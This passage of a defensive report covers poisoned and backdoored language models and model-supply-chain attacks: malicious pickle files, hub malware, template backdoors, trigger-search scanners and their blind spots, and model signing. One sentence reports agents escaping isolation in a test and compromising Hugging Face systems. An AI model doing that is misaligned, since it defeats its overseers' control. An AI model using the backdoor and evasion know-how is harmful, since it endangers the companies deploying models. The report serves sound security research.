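A small leak of this kind can occur without any tampering. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026), Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues put four-digit PINs in a model's prompt and gave it unrelated tasks. From about 20 outputs, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly. The attacker must run the same model and test every candidate, which is easy for the 10,000 possible PINs but impossible for an unknown circuit.

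The attacks depend on different conditions, and a company can block each one by removing a condition it needs.

| Attack | Outsiders can question the model | The model can reach the network | The company runs unreviewed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model built to leak | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Secrets stolen through model code | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Data sent out through an agent's tools | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
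| Secrets hidden in published text | Not needed, but outsiders must see the text | Not needed | Not needed |

The leaky base model also works only if the company trains on its queries without masking them, and the agent attack works only if the agent can read stored data. "Outsiders" includes customers, contractors and anyone with a stolen account. If only employees can use the model, the first two attacks require an insider's help, which makes them much harder but not impossible.

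A chip designer could therefore restrict a model fine-tuned on its layouts to internal use, cut off the model's network access, and load it without any code from the provider. If customers need an assistant too, the company can give them a separate model that was never given the layouts. These measures protect against theft, but not against sabotage or biased advice.

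## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

The attacks described so far took place in experiments. Most of the malicious models that security companies have found in circulation are cruder and carry ordinary malware. Nearly all the reports concern Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open-weight models.

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), a yearly report from a company that sells software security tools, counts 1.4 million new models on Hugging Face in 2025 and 495 malicious ones with live payloads, or about one in 2,800 if all 495 were among the new models. The payloads JFrog names are code rather than behaviour a model has learned. They steal login details, run system commands or open a reverse shell (a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine).

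### Why opening a model file can run code

Many developers save models with pickle, a module of the Python programming language that converts the objects in a program's memory into a file and back. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, usually saves models as compressed pickle files. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and an instruction can call other Python functions, including ones that start programs. ReversingLabs, a security company, explains that Python carries out the instructions as it reads them. An attacker's code therefore runs as soon as someone loads the model.

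Formats other than pickle can also be risky. According to JFrog (2025), models saved with TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, can run code when someone loads or uses them.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid this problem. A safetensors file holds the weights as labelled arrays of numbers, and loading it copies them into memory without running any code from the file. Hive Security, a security blog, advises extra scrutiny for any model that has no safetensors version. A converted copy can be trusted only if the conversion can be trusted. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch model to attack the service that converts files to safetensors.

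The format also protects only one part of what a user downloads.

| Part of the download | How it can do harm | Does safetensors prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file in pickle format | Runs code when someone loads it | Yes |
| The weights themselves | Can contain a learned backdoor | No |
| Custom model code | Can run malware or steal fine-tuning data | No |
| Configuration files | Can make the software load further code | No |
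| Chat template | Can add hidden instructions to a prompt | No |
| Bundled scripts | Run malware if the user starts them | No |

### Malware on the hub

In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with harmful payloads. One of them opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network, so the uploader may have been a researcher. A second account then published the same payload with a different address and a warning not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy computer full of fake secrets to the attacker's server, but received no commands before the connection ended a day later. Most of the malicious-looking code on the hub at the time came from researchers testing what they could do without being stopped, such as opening a calculator on the user's screen. However, users reported real harm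 from another model on the second account, and Hugging Face blocked it.

Early in 2025, ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained reverse shells and that the site's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual way, which probably hid them from the scanner. The files were also broken partway through. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before it searched for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error. Python doesn't check first, so it ran the malicious code at the start of the file before it reached the broken part. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless file of its own, and thought the two models were probably tests of the method. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report and changed the scanner.

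That repair fixed one weakness, but Picklescan relies on a list of functions known to be dangerous, and attackers can look for dangerous functions that aren't on it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) reported that the security firm had uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on the hub without any scanner detecting it.

An attacker can also spread malware without tampering with the model file. In May 2026, a malicious repository reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), it imitated a genuine OpenAI release called Privacy Filter and copied the description almost word for word, but added instructions to run an included script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

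The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers, so they are a poor measure of how many people it harmed. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer also found six repositories on another account with nearly the same script, most of them named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Safetensors would not have helped anyone who ran the script, but a company that loaded only the weights, with its own software, would have been safe from it.

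### The right name but the wrong model

Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's account name and the model's own name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that after an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Software that fetched the model by name would then download the attacker's version.

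If the original model disappears, users' software stops working, which gives them some warning. But if the owner moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the software keeps working and users get no warning. When an attacker registers the old account's name, the redirection ends and the same request downloads the attacker's model.

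Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this as a demonstration on two cloud services that offer models from the hub, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each, they found models whose owners had deleted their accounts, took over one of the names and uploaded a model with a reverse shell. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments that ran them, although on Google's service this was a container with limited access to anything else. Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared. A company can protect itself by keeping its own copy of each model it has vetted, along with the file's hash, instead of fetching the model by name each time. Signatures, discussed later, can also show who released a file.

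An intruder in the hub's systems might be able to replace official models without changing their names. In July 2026, according to Zeng and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped their isolation during an internal security test and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

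### What a flag from a scanner means

Hugging Face shows results from several scanners on its file pages, and VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that these now include its own. *4M Models Scanned*, by the security company Protect AI, appears to have the latest full count. By 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The Next Web (2026) still quoted these figures in May 2026.

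If each flagged model had its own repository, about 3.7 per cent of repositories would contain one. This is not the share that contains malware, because a file can be flagged just for being able to run arbitrary code, which its author could use to do harm. Protect AI treats that ability as unsafe "regardless of intent", because an attacker can disguise harmful code as something innocent.

JFrog examined all the models that the hub marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96 per cent of the flags to be false positives. Many came from a common Python function that can be dangerous but also has legitimate uses in machine-learning libraries. At least 28,000 other models carried the label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog sells a scanner that promises fewer false alarms, so it had an interest in finding many false positives.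 Still, JFrog counts only models with a harmful payload, and this difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap between its 495 models and Protect AI's 51,700.

The scanners also missed real threats. JFrog describes a model marked safe that downloaded a second, malicious model when someone loaded it.

If a scanner flags a model, a company can usually find a safetensors version of it or choose another model, without settling whether the flag is justified. A clean scan does not rule out a learned backdoor. Protect AI and JFrog look for some backdoors built into a model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), but a backdoor made by changing the weights leaves the architecture unchanged.

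### Backdoors in chat templates

A chat model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which a small program called the chat template assembles from the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The template runs every time someone uses the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the template. The altered template checks the user's latest message for a trigger and, if it finds one, adds a hidden instruction above the operator's own. The model then follows that instruction as if the operator had written it. The customer faces the same problem as with a poisoned model, although this is not model poisoning in the strict sense, because the weights and training data are unchanged.

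The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. When the trigger was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 per cent to 15 per cent, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Without the trigger, accuracy hardly changed. For any conversation that lacks the trigger, the altered template gives the model exactly the same input as the original, so benchmarks without the trigger cannot reveal the alteration.

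Results for agents varied more. On one set of tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61 per cent of cases with one model and 69 per cent with another, but in only 19 per cent with Qwen3-8B, which often kept working on the user's task or ran out of room for reasoning before acting. Defences against prompt injection had little effect because they examine text from users or tools, and the template adds its instruction elsewhere. On a second set of tasks, one defence cut the attack's success rate on a model from 83 to 36 per cent, but the model then failed all its ordinary tasks.

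Template backdoors suit the GGUF format, which packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file. People use it to run compressed models on their own hardware. Developers often publish only the full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the GGUF versions, so a customer may have no official file to compare hashes with. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered GGUF files to the hub, the scanners raised no warnings. The researchers later removed the files. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the study appeared. The study does not report any criminal use of such templates.

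This backdoor is much easier to find than one in the weights, because a template is readable text. A company can extract it and compare it line by line with the template in the developer's official release. Many differences will be innocent, since people often adapt templates to their own needs. A company that needs only one model can avoid having to judge them by running the model with the official template. Checking every template on the hub may also be feasible, although Fogel and colleagues think the innocent differences would produce too many false alarms to handle. In April 2026, the hub's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates. Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take about 1,040 hours, which a small team could manage, but it would also have to keep up with new ones.

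### Whether anyone has planted a learned backdoor for real use

Security companies also use "backdoor" for malware that gives an attacker remote access, so headlines can give the impression that learned backdoors are already common. The Next Web, for example, wrote that JFrog and ReversingLabs had found "models containing hidden backdoors", but the cases the two companies describe in detail are reverse shells that start when someone loads the file.

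In 2023, the company Mithril Security published PoisonGPT, a demonstration that involved changing a model's weights. According to Zeng and colleagues, researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, to repeat one chosen falsehood. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed that it performed normally on standard benchmarks. The demonstration showed that someone could put a poisoned model on the hub, but it did not show that criminals were doing so.

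*Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by Verma and Patel, lists a 2023 case of backdoored models distributed through cloud registries, without naming a model or victim. None of the reports discussed here documents a learned backdoor that someone planted for real use in a widely deployed model.

There are good reasons to think such backdoors are rare. Malware in a file works as soon as the victim opens it, and criminals already know how to write it. For a poisoned model to work, people have to use it, its trigger has to appear and, if the aim is theft, it has to be running in an agent with access to something valuable. The fake Privacy Filter was a simpler method for someone who wants passwords from anybody.

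The lack of confirmed cases of learned backdoors is weak evidence that there are none, because scanners and victims can easily miss them. If 20 poisoned models were in use and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being discovered and reported, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery for each, that would fall to about one in a million. Nobody knows the real discovery rate, but detectors perform poorly without a clean reference model, which suggests that it is low.

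Learned backdoors are probably much rarer than malicious code, though a few could exist without anyone knowing. This is less reassuring for a chip designer or drug maker than for most users. Most recorded incidents were researchers' tests or the work of thieves who would take anyone's passwords. A rival who wanted one company's designs could poison a model meant only for that company, and the file might never appear on a public hub.

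## Searching a model for hidden triggers: Microsoft's scanner and the ToxScreen benchmark

A company that suspects a model has a hidden trigger can search for it. A working trigger is better evidence than an odd-looking neuron, because anyone can add it to a prompt and see what the model does. But there are too many possible triggers to test them all, so a practical search needs some clue about where to look. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token phrases, and a trigger may be longer or not a phrase at all.

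### How Microsoft's scanner works

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) looked for hidden triggers in the parts of the training data that a language model memorises. They found that poisoned models reproduce poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. Their scanner needs the model's files but no further training. It works in four steps.

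1. **Drawing out memorised text.** In a chat model's input, a marker opens the user's turn and the user's message follows. The scanner supplies the text up to that marker and stops, so the model writes a user's message itself, often one it remembers from fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token.
2. **Finding recurring fragments.** The scanner sorts the outputs into groups of similar texts and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins strings that overlap and takes the results from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
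3. **Ranking candidate triggers.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. **Testing the best candidates.** The scanner adds each of the ten to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

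The score in the third step is, in outline,

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts *p* of [*γA*(*x*, *p*) + *δH*(*x*, *p*) + *ζD*(*x*, *p*)]

where *x* is the candidate and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are constants that balance the three parts. *A* measures how strongly the model's attention mechanism connects the words of the prompt to the candidate. *H* is the entropy of the output, which is low when the next token is easy to predict. *D* is the log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, settles on the payload and abandons its normal answer.

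### What 36 out of 41 shows

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models (88 per cent) and none of 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses, the third step ranked a piece of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the second step had already lost the trigger.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarm in 13 tests is (1 − *f*)¹³. That chance is 5 per cent when *f* is about 0.21, so finding none is compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a false-positive rate of up to 21 per cent. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1 per cent would take 299 clean models without a false alarm. One of the 13 came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. A person who read that phrase could probably have dismissed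 it, so a false alarm from this scanner should be easier to resolve than one from a weight detector.

The detection rate has a different weakness. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same payload, a fixed hostile sentence. The researchers made 39 of them from five base models and poisoned half of the training examples. Training on so many copies of a trigger gives a model many chances to memorise it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the memory step on a backdoor of their own. Its trigger was an attitude to a topic, and only about 5 per cent of the training examples contained it. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

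Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that write insecure code when the trigger is present, and found working triggers in five. One of these triggers looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. For these models, the fourth step ran a program that checks the answers for security flaws, because insecure answers to different tasks do not resemble one another. The first three steps require no knowledge of the payload, but the fourth requires the user to know what kind of harm to measure, so a drug maker worried about biased advice would have to write its own test for bias.

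Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Near misses and ordinary circuits

A search is easier if it does not have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less easily activated by part of the trigger, with no clear pattern by size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger could also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

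An attacker may be able to stop near misses from activating the backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a little training on clean data had this effect, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could also train a model specifically to ignore near misses.

The attention pattern may not be universal either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. During pretraining, the models' developers had planted backdoors that switch the output to another language. The triggers largely activated the same attention heads (units of the attention mechanism) that the models normally use for that language. If other backdoors also reuse ordinary parts of a model, a scanner that looks for unusual internal activity will have less to detect.

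### ToxScreen: recognising a trigger in a list

In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark published in July, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger search on a much wider range of backdoors. They poisoned about 800 models, made from six base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The payloads made a model answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, adopt a very negative tone, or speak badly of one named person. The triggers included single words, longer phrases, a writing style and a topic.

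The tester in this benchmark has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model. The tester also does not know whether the model is poisoned. A company is in much the same position if it downloads a checkpoint from a stranger who does not name the base model.

The simplest method worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

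These numbers measure how well a tester could recognise a trigger that was already on the list of candidates. Without that help, a tester would first have to get the trigger onto the list. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include a particular one-token trigger only 19 per cent of the time. Trying the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would take about 19 million runs, which is feasible for a large company, but trying every two-token phrase would take about 2.5 trillion. The researchers also inserted each candidate where they had placed the trigger in training, a position that a real tester would not know.

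Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger instead of picking one from a list. Gradients indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. A typical method starts with a meaningless string and keeps swapping tokens to make a compliant answer more likely. None of the three ever recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make even an unpoisoned model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks are probably far more common than triggers, so a search that accepts any input that makes the model comply will usually find a jailbreak first.

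### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

The same confusion affected the token look-up. In some settings, so many candidates produced the feared behaviour that the trigger did not stand out, even when it ranked first.

| Model and payload | Rank of the planted trigger | How the other candidates did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, answers harmful requests | 1 | Half of them worked on at least 53 per cent of prompts |
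| Qwen3-4B, labels harmful requests safe | 1 | 97 per cent of them changed the label |
| OLMo-3-7B, labels harmful requests safe | 23 | 22 did better than the trigger |
| Qwen3-4B, answers harmful requests | 345 | 344 did better than the trigger |

Hughes and colleagues consider it a warning sign in itself when almost any string can jailbreak a model. But it is weak evidence of poisoning, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, as Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. A company has good reason to reject such a model whether or not it was poisoned.

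To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the ToxScreen researchers measured a kind of curvature. Let *B*(*θ*, *x*) be a number that shows how strongly the model's internal activity points towards a refusal, given weights *θ* and input *x*. The measure is

*σ*₁ = the largest singular value of ∂²*B* / ∂*θ*∂*x*

It shows how much a small change in the input can alter the influence of the weights on the refusal. When a model refuses a harmful request, that influence is sensitive to the input and *σ*₁ is large. A trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so *σ*₁ drops. For each candidate *c*, the researchers calculated the ratio

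*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁ with *c* / *σ*₁ without *c*

Discarding every candidate with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The chart of this result shows only one average per model size for the planted triggers, so it's unclear how often the filter would fail on a particular model. The method also needs a measure like *B* for the behaviour being tested. Researchers can build one for refusal and for tone, but there is no obvious equivalent for a subtle fault in a circuit.

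TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, offered an easier check for tampering. Poisoned models' scores on it differed by up to 10 per cent from those of clean models with the same fine-tuning, while their scores on three other benchmarks stayed close. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that made the model negative raised it. However, each comparison used a clean model that differed only in the poison, and a tester in ToxScreen does not have one. A company could compare the score with that of the declared base model, but legitimate fine-tuning can change the score too.

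### When the trigger is a topic or a situation

A search through tokens cannot find a trigger that isn't a particular string. One ToxScreen backdoor made models speak badly of a well-known businessman when the prompt was about him, with no special word needed. It worked between 55 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues regard it as the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because a defender who does not already suspect that target has nothing to search for. A backdoor could target one supplier or one class of compound in the same way.

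When a trigger is a topic, related topics tend to activate it too, which gives a tester a better chance of finding it. The researchers trained one model to stop refusing requests when a prompt mentioned one US president by any of several names. The names of two other presidents had the same effect on up to 97 per cent of prompts, although neither had appeared in the poisoned data.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify a topic trigger from a known payload. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the payload, then compared those changes with known concepts in the model to interpret them. The method worked on simple backdoors built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

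Haselhorst and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by looking for prompts on which the suspect model does something unusual. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank each prompt *x* by

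*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*(copy, *x*) − *h*(suspect, *x*)‖

where *h* is a model's internal activity at one layer and the sum covers all layers.

The backdoor that reacted to an attitude was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a series of children's novels. On a related measure, prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while prompts that only came close to it scored 3.7 above. For a backdoor that needed two conditions at once (the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy view), the figures were 7.0 and 3.7. The first backdoor would be easy to detect, but the second could easily be confused with prompts that look odd for innocent reasons.

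The method gives a person a list to review but does not determine whether a model has a backdoor, and it works only if the prompts come close to the trigger. An AI model wrote the 5,180 test prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups on topics close to the triggers. A chip design company could improve its chances by using prompts from its own projects, because an attacker who wanted its designs would expect the trigger to appear there. It should also expect false leads, because a model legitimately trained in chip design would probably differ from its copy on those prompts.

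Hughes and colleagues tried the disguise described earlier, training the poisoned model to match a clean one on ordinary inputs, and found that it weakened some backdoors. Those that changed the model's tone mostly survived in the smaller models, but the average success rate of those that switched off refusals was about 9 per cent, compared with 39 per cent without the disguise. The largest model they tried it on, with 8 billion weights, lost much of its general ability. Haselhorst and colleagues also report that an attacker could not suppress the signal they use without weakening the backdoor.

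### TrojAI and the scanner for poisoned code models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up a programme called TrojAI to develop and test backdoor detectors. NIST ran detectors submitted by research teams on clean and poisoned models that the teams had not seen. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included language models. Hasan and Hossain (2026) report in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that a detector called BAIT led the rankings in Round 19.

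BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. If a poisoned model has learned to produce a fixed text, giving it the first token of that text often makes it write the rest, whatever the prompt and even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and checks whether the same continuation follows across many prompts. In its developers' tests on 153 models, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

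BAIT did less well when other researchers tested it. On three of the base models used by Bullwinkel and colleagues, it found 43, 92 and 77 per cent of the poisoned versions, while Microsoft's scanner found 67, 100 and 83 per cent. BAIT did worst on models that write code. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave it the correct first token of the payload, but it still recovered the planted code in only 43 per cent of 84 poisoned models. In a normal scan, it flagged 70 per cent of clean models. Clean code can cause false alarms because it is often repetitive (the word "month" may lead to the same list of months every time), and planted code is harder to detect because a poisoned model can write the same security flaw with different variable names.

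Yan and colleagues designed a scanner called CodeScan for this problem. The user chooses a type of security flaw and supplies 20 unfinished pieces of code in which the flaw could appear. CodeScan adds one token to each piece, lets the model continue, and compares the structure of the results, ignoring names and values. If many of them share a structure, another AI model judges whether it contains the flaw. CodeScan repeats this with other tokens until it finds the flaw or runs out of tokens or time.

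The researchers tested 117 models. Among those with about 7 billion weights, CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned ones and recovered the right flaw in 81. It also flagged 2 of 27 clean models, or 7.4 per cent. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be from about 1 to 24 per cent. Scanning a model for one type of flaw took just under an hour on average.

CodeScan's main weakness is that the user has to name the flaws to look for, and a scan that finds none of them does not show whether the code has others. The main tests covered three well-known flaws, such as switching off the check of a server's identity. A software company can make a sensible list of common flaws, but a chip designer would find it harder to list every fault that a rival might want in a circuit.

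### Tests for customers without the weights

CodeScan only needs to send text to a model and read the replies, so in principle a customer can use it through a vendor's interface. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 prompts, a complete scan for one flaw takes a million requests, which the vendor may charge for or block. The interface must also let the customer start the model in the middle of a piece of code.

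Hasan and Hossain tested a method that needs much less computation, which they call self-feeding. The tester sends the model an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then sends each reply back as the next message for up to ten steps. They expected the conversation to drift towards whatever the model had seen most in fine-tuning, including the poisoned examples. They tried 20 opening messages on each of six poisoned models with between 3 and 15 billion weights.

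At least one conversation activated the backdoor in five of the six models. Overall, 23 of the 120 conversations did so (19 per cent), while repeating the opening message worked for only 1 of the 120. The success rate varied between models. Half of the conversations worked on one model, only one in 20 worked on each of two others, and none worked on the sixth. At a rate of one in 20, a set of 20 conversations would miss the backdoor 36 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent of the time if every conversation had a 19 per cent chance of activating it.

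The experiment was also very favourable to the tester. Poisoned examples made up 80 per cent of the fine-tuning data, so any drift towards that data was almost certain to reach them. Each payload was a label naming the type of attack, which a keyword search could spot. Even so, the search raised false alarms in two conversations with a clean model, one of which had only mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. With a smaller share of poisoned examples and a payload that looks like normal advice, the method would probably find much less. It takes at most 200 requests, so a customer loses little by trying it, but a clean result is not good evidence that a model is safe.

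### What no search can guarantee

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are beyond any practical search. Their first theorem is about testers who can only query a model. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. An attacker can then turn any classifier *h* into a backdoored version *h*′ such that, for every efficient test *T*,

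|Pr[*T* accepts *h*] − Pr[*T* accepts *h*′]| is negligible

where *T* can send the classifier any inputs it likes, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the attacker's key gets longer. Even a tester who can query both versions cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ.

The backdoor checks whether the input contains a valid signature of itself. The attacker, who holds the secret key, can sign any input by changing it slightly. Each input needs a different signature, and seeing one doesn't help anyone make another. A scanner that looks for a recurring phrase would therefore find nothing. The theorem doesn't cover testers who can read the weights, who might be able to see the part that checks signatures.

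The second theorem covers testers who have both the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. These use random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what follows. The attacker trains the model correctly on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can tell the result from a clean model, provided that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to the mathematics of modern encryption, is as hard as cryptographers believe. The researchers proved a similar result for simple neural networks with one layer of random weights, under a different assumption about hardness.

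In both theorems, the attacker controls the training or the finished model. The second theorem does not cover transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, so it does not show that the backdoors in this section are undetectable. The theorems do rule out a scanner that can certify any given model as free of backdoors, so a vendor that claims to have one is overstating what its product can do.

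### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a tester can't always find a backdoor, it may still be possible to disable it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this can come with a mathematical guarantee when the correct answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose the right answer *f*(*x*) is a linear function of the input. Then, for any random *r*,

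*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

To get an answer for an input *x*, the user runs the model on *x* + *r* and *r*, which both look random, and subtracts one answer from the other. A trigger hidden in *x* therefore never reaches the model in a form that would activate the backdoor. Repeating this with different values of *r* reduces the effect of any wrong answers. The method works even on undetectable backdoors and needs no access to the weights. However, the user must know what kind of function the right answers follow, and nobody knows such a function for writing code or choosing a supplier.

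For language models, researchers rely on methods without guarantees. Iwahana and colleagues add a second backdoor to the suspect model, with a trigger they know, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. They hope this also removes the unknown backdoor. The method relies on their finding that triggers with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, different triggers of the same type mostly scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the model's middle and later layers, and triggers of different types scored 0.6 to 0.8.

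They tested the method mainly on backdoors that switch off refusals, in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They report that it greatly reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate, preserved the quality of the models' answers and worked better than existing defences. The defender has to know the attacker's aim, because the second backdoor must have the same aim. A company could repeat the process for theft, sabotage and biased advice, but each of those covers many different payloads. It would also be planting a harmful behaviour in its own model, and would have to make sure the behaviour was gone afterwards.

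Pruning has had mixed results. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads from their poisoned models. The average success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals fell from about 21 to 10 per cent, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their MMLU score. Backdoors that change the tone were harder to remove. When the researchers pruned 90 per cent of the model, these backdoors became more effective, while the MMLU score fell to the level of guessing.

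Researchers could measure how well all these practical methods worked because they had planted the backdoors themselves and knew the triggers. A company trying to remove an unknown backdoor can't measure success this way. If the payload never appears afterwards, that may be because nobody has used the trigger or because, as in *Sleeper Agents*, the training only made the backdoor harder to find. Removal is therefore better for reducing the risk in a model that a company already has good reason to trust than for making a suspicious model safe.

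## Proving where a model came from: OpenSSF Model Signing and AI bills of materials

A scan can find reasons to suspect a model but can't show that it is safe, so a company also needs to know who made the model and who has changed it since. Model signing links a set of files to its publisher, and an AI bill of materials lists what went into an AI system.

OpenSSF Model Signing and AI bills of materials both rely on cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, but an attacker who replaces a file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it too. Publishers can solve this problem with a digital signature, which they calculate from the hash using a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and an attacker without the private key can't produce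 a valid one for a changed file.

### One model from release to loading

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. In an invented example, a firm called Saffron Software has fine-tuned an assistant for the cookery publisher. The release is a folder with the weights, the configuration files, the chat template and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signing tool calculates a hash for every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the whole manifest and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.

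The publisher also needs to know whose key made the signature. Saffron could use a certificate from an established issuer, a key it has given the publisher directly, or Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address, and gets a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that account. Mihai Maruseac, the project's lead, recommends Sigstore on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) because signers then have no long-term key to protect. Sigstore can also record each signature in a public log, where Saffron could spot a signature that somebody else made in its name. A signature made with a company's own key doesn't have to appear in a public log.

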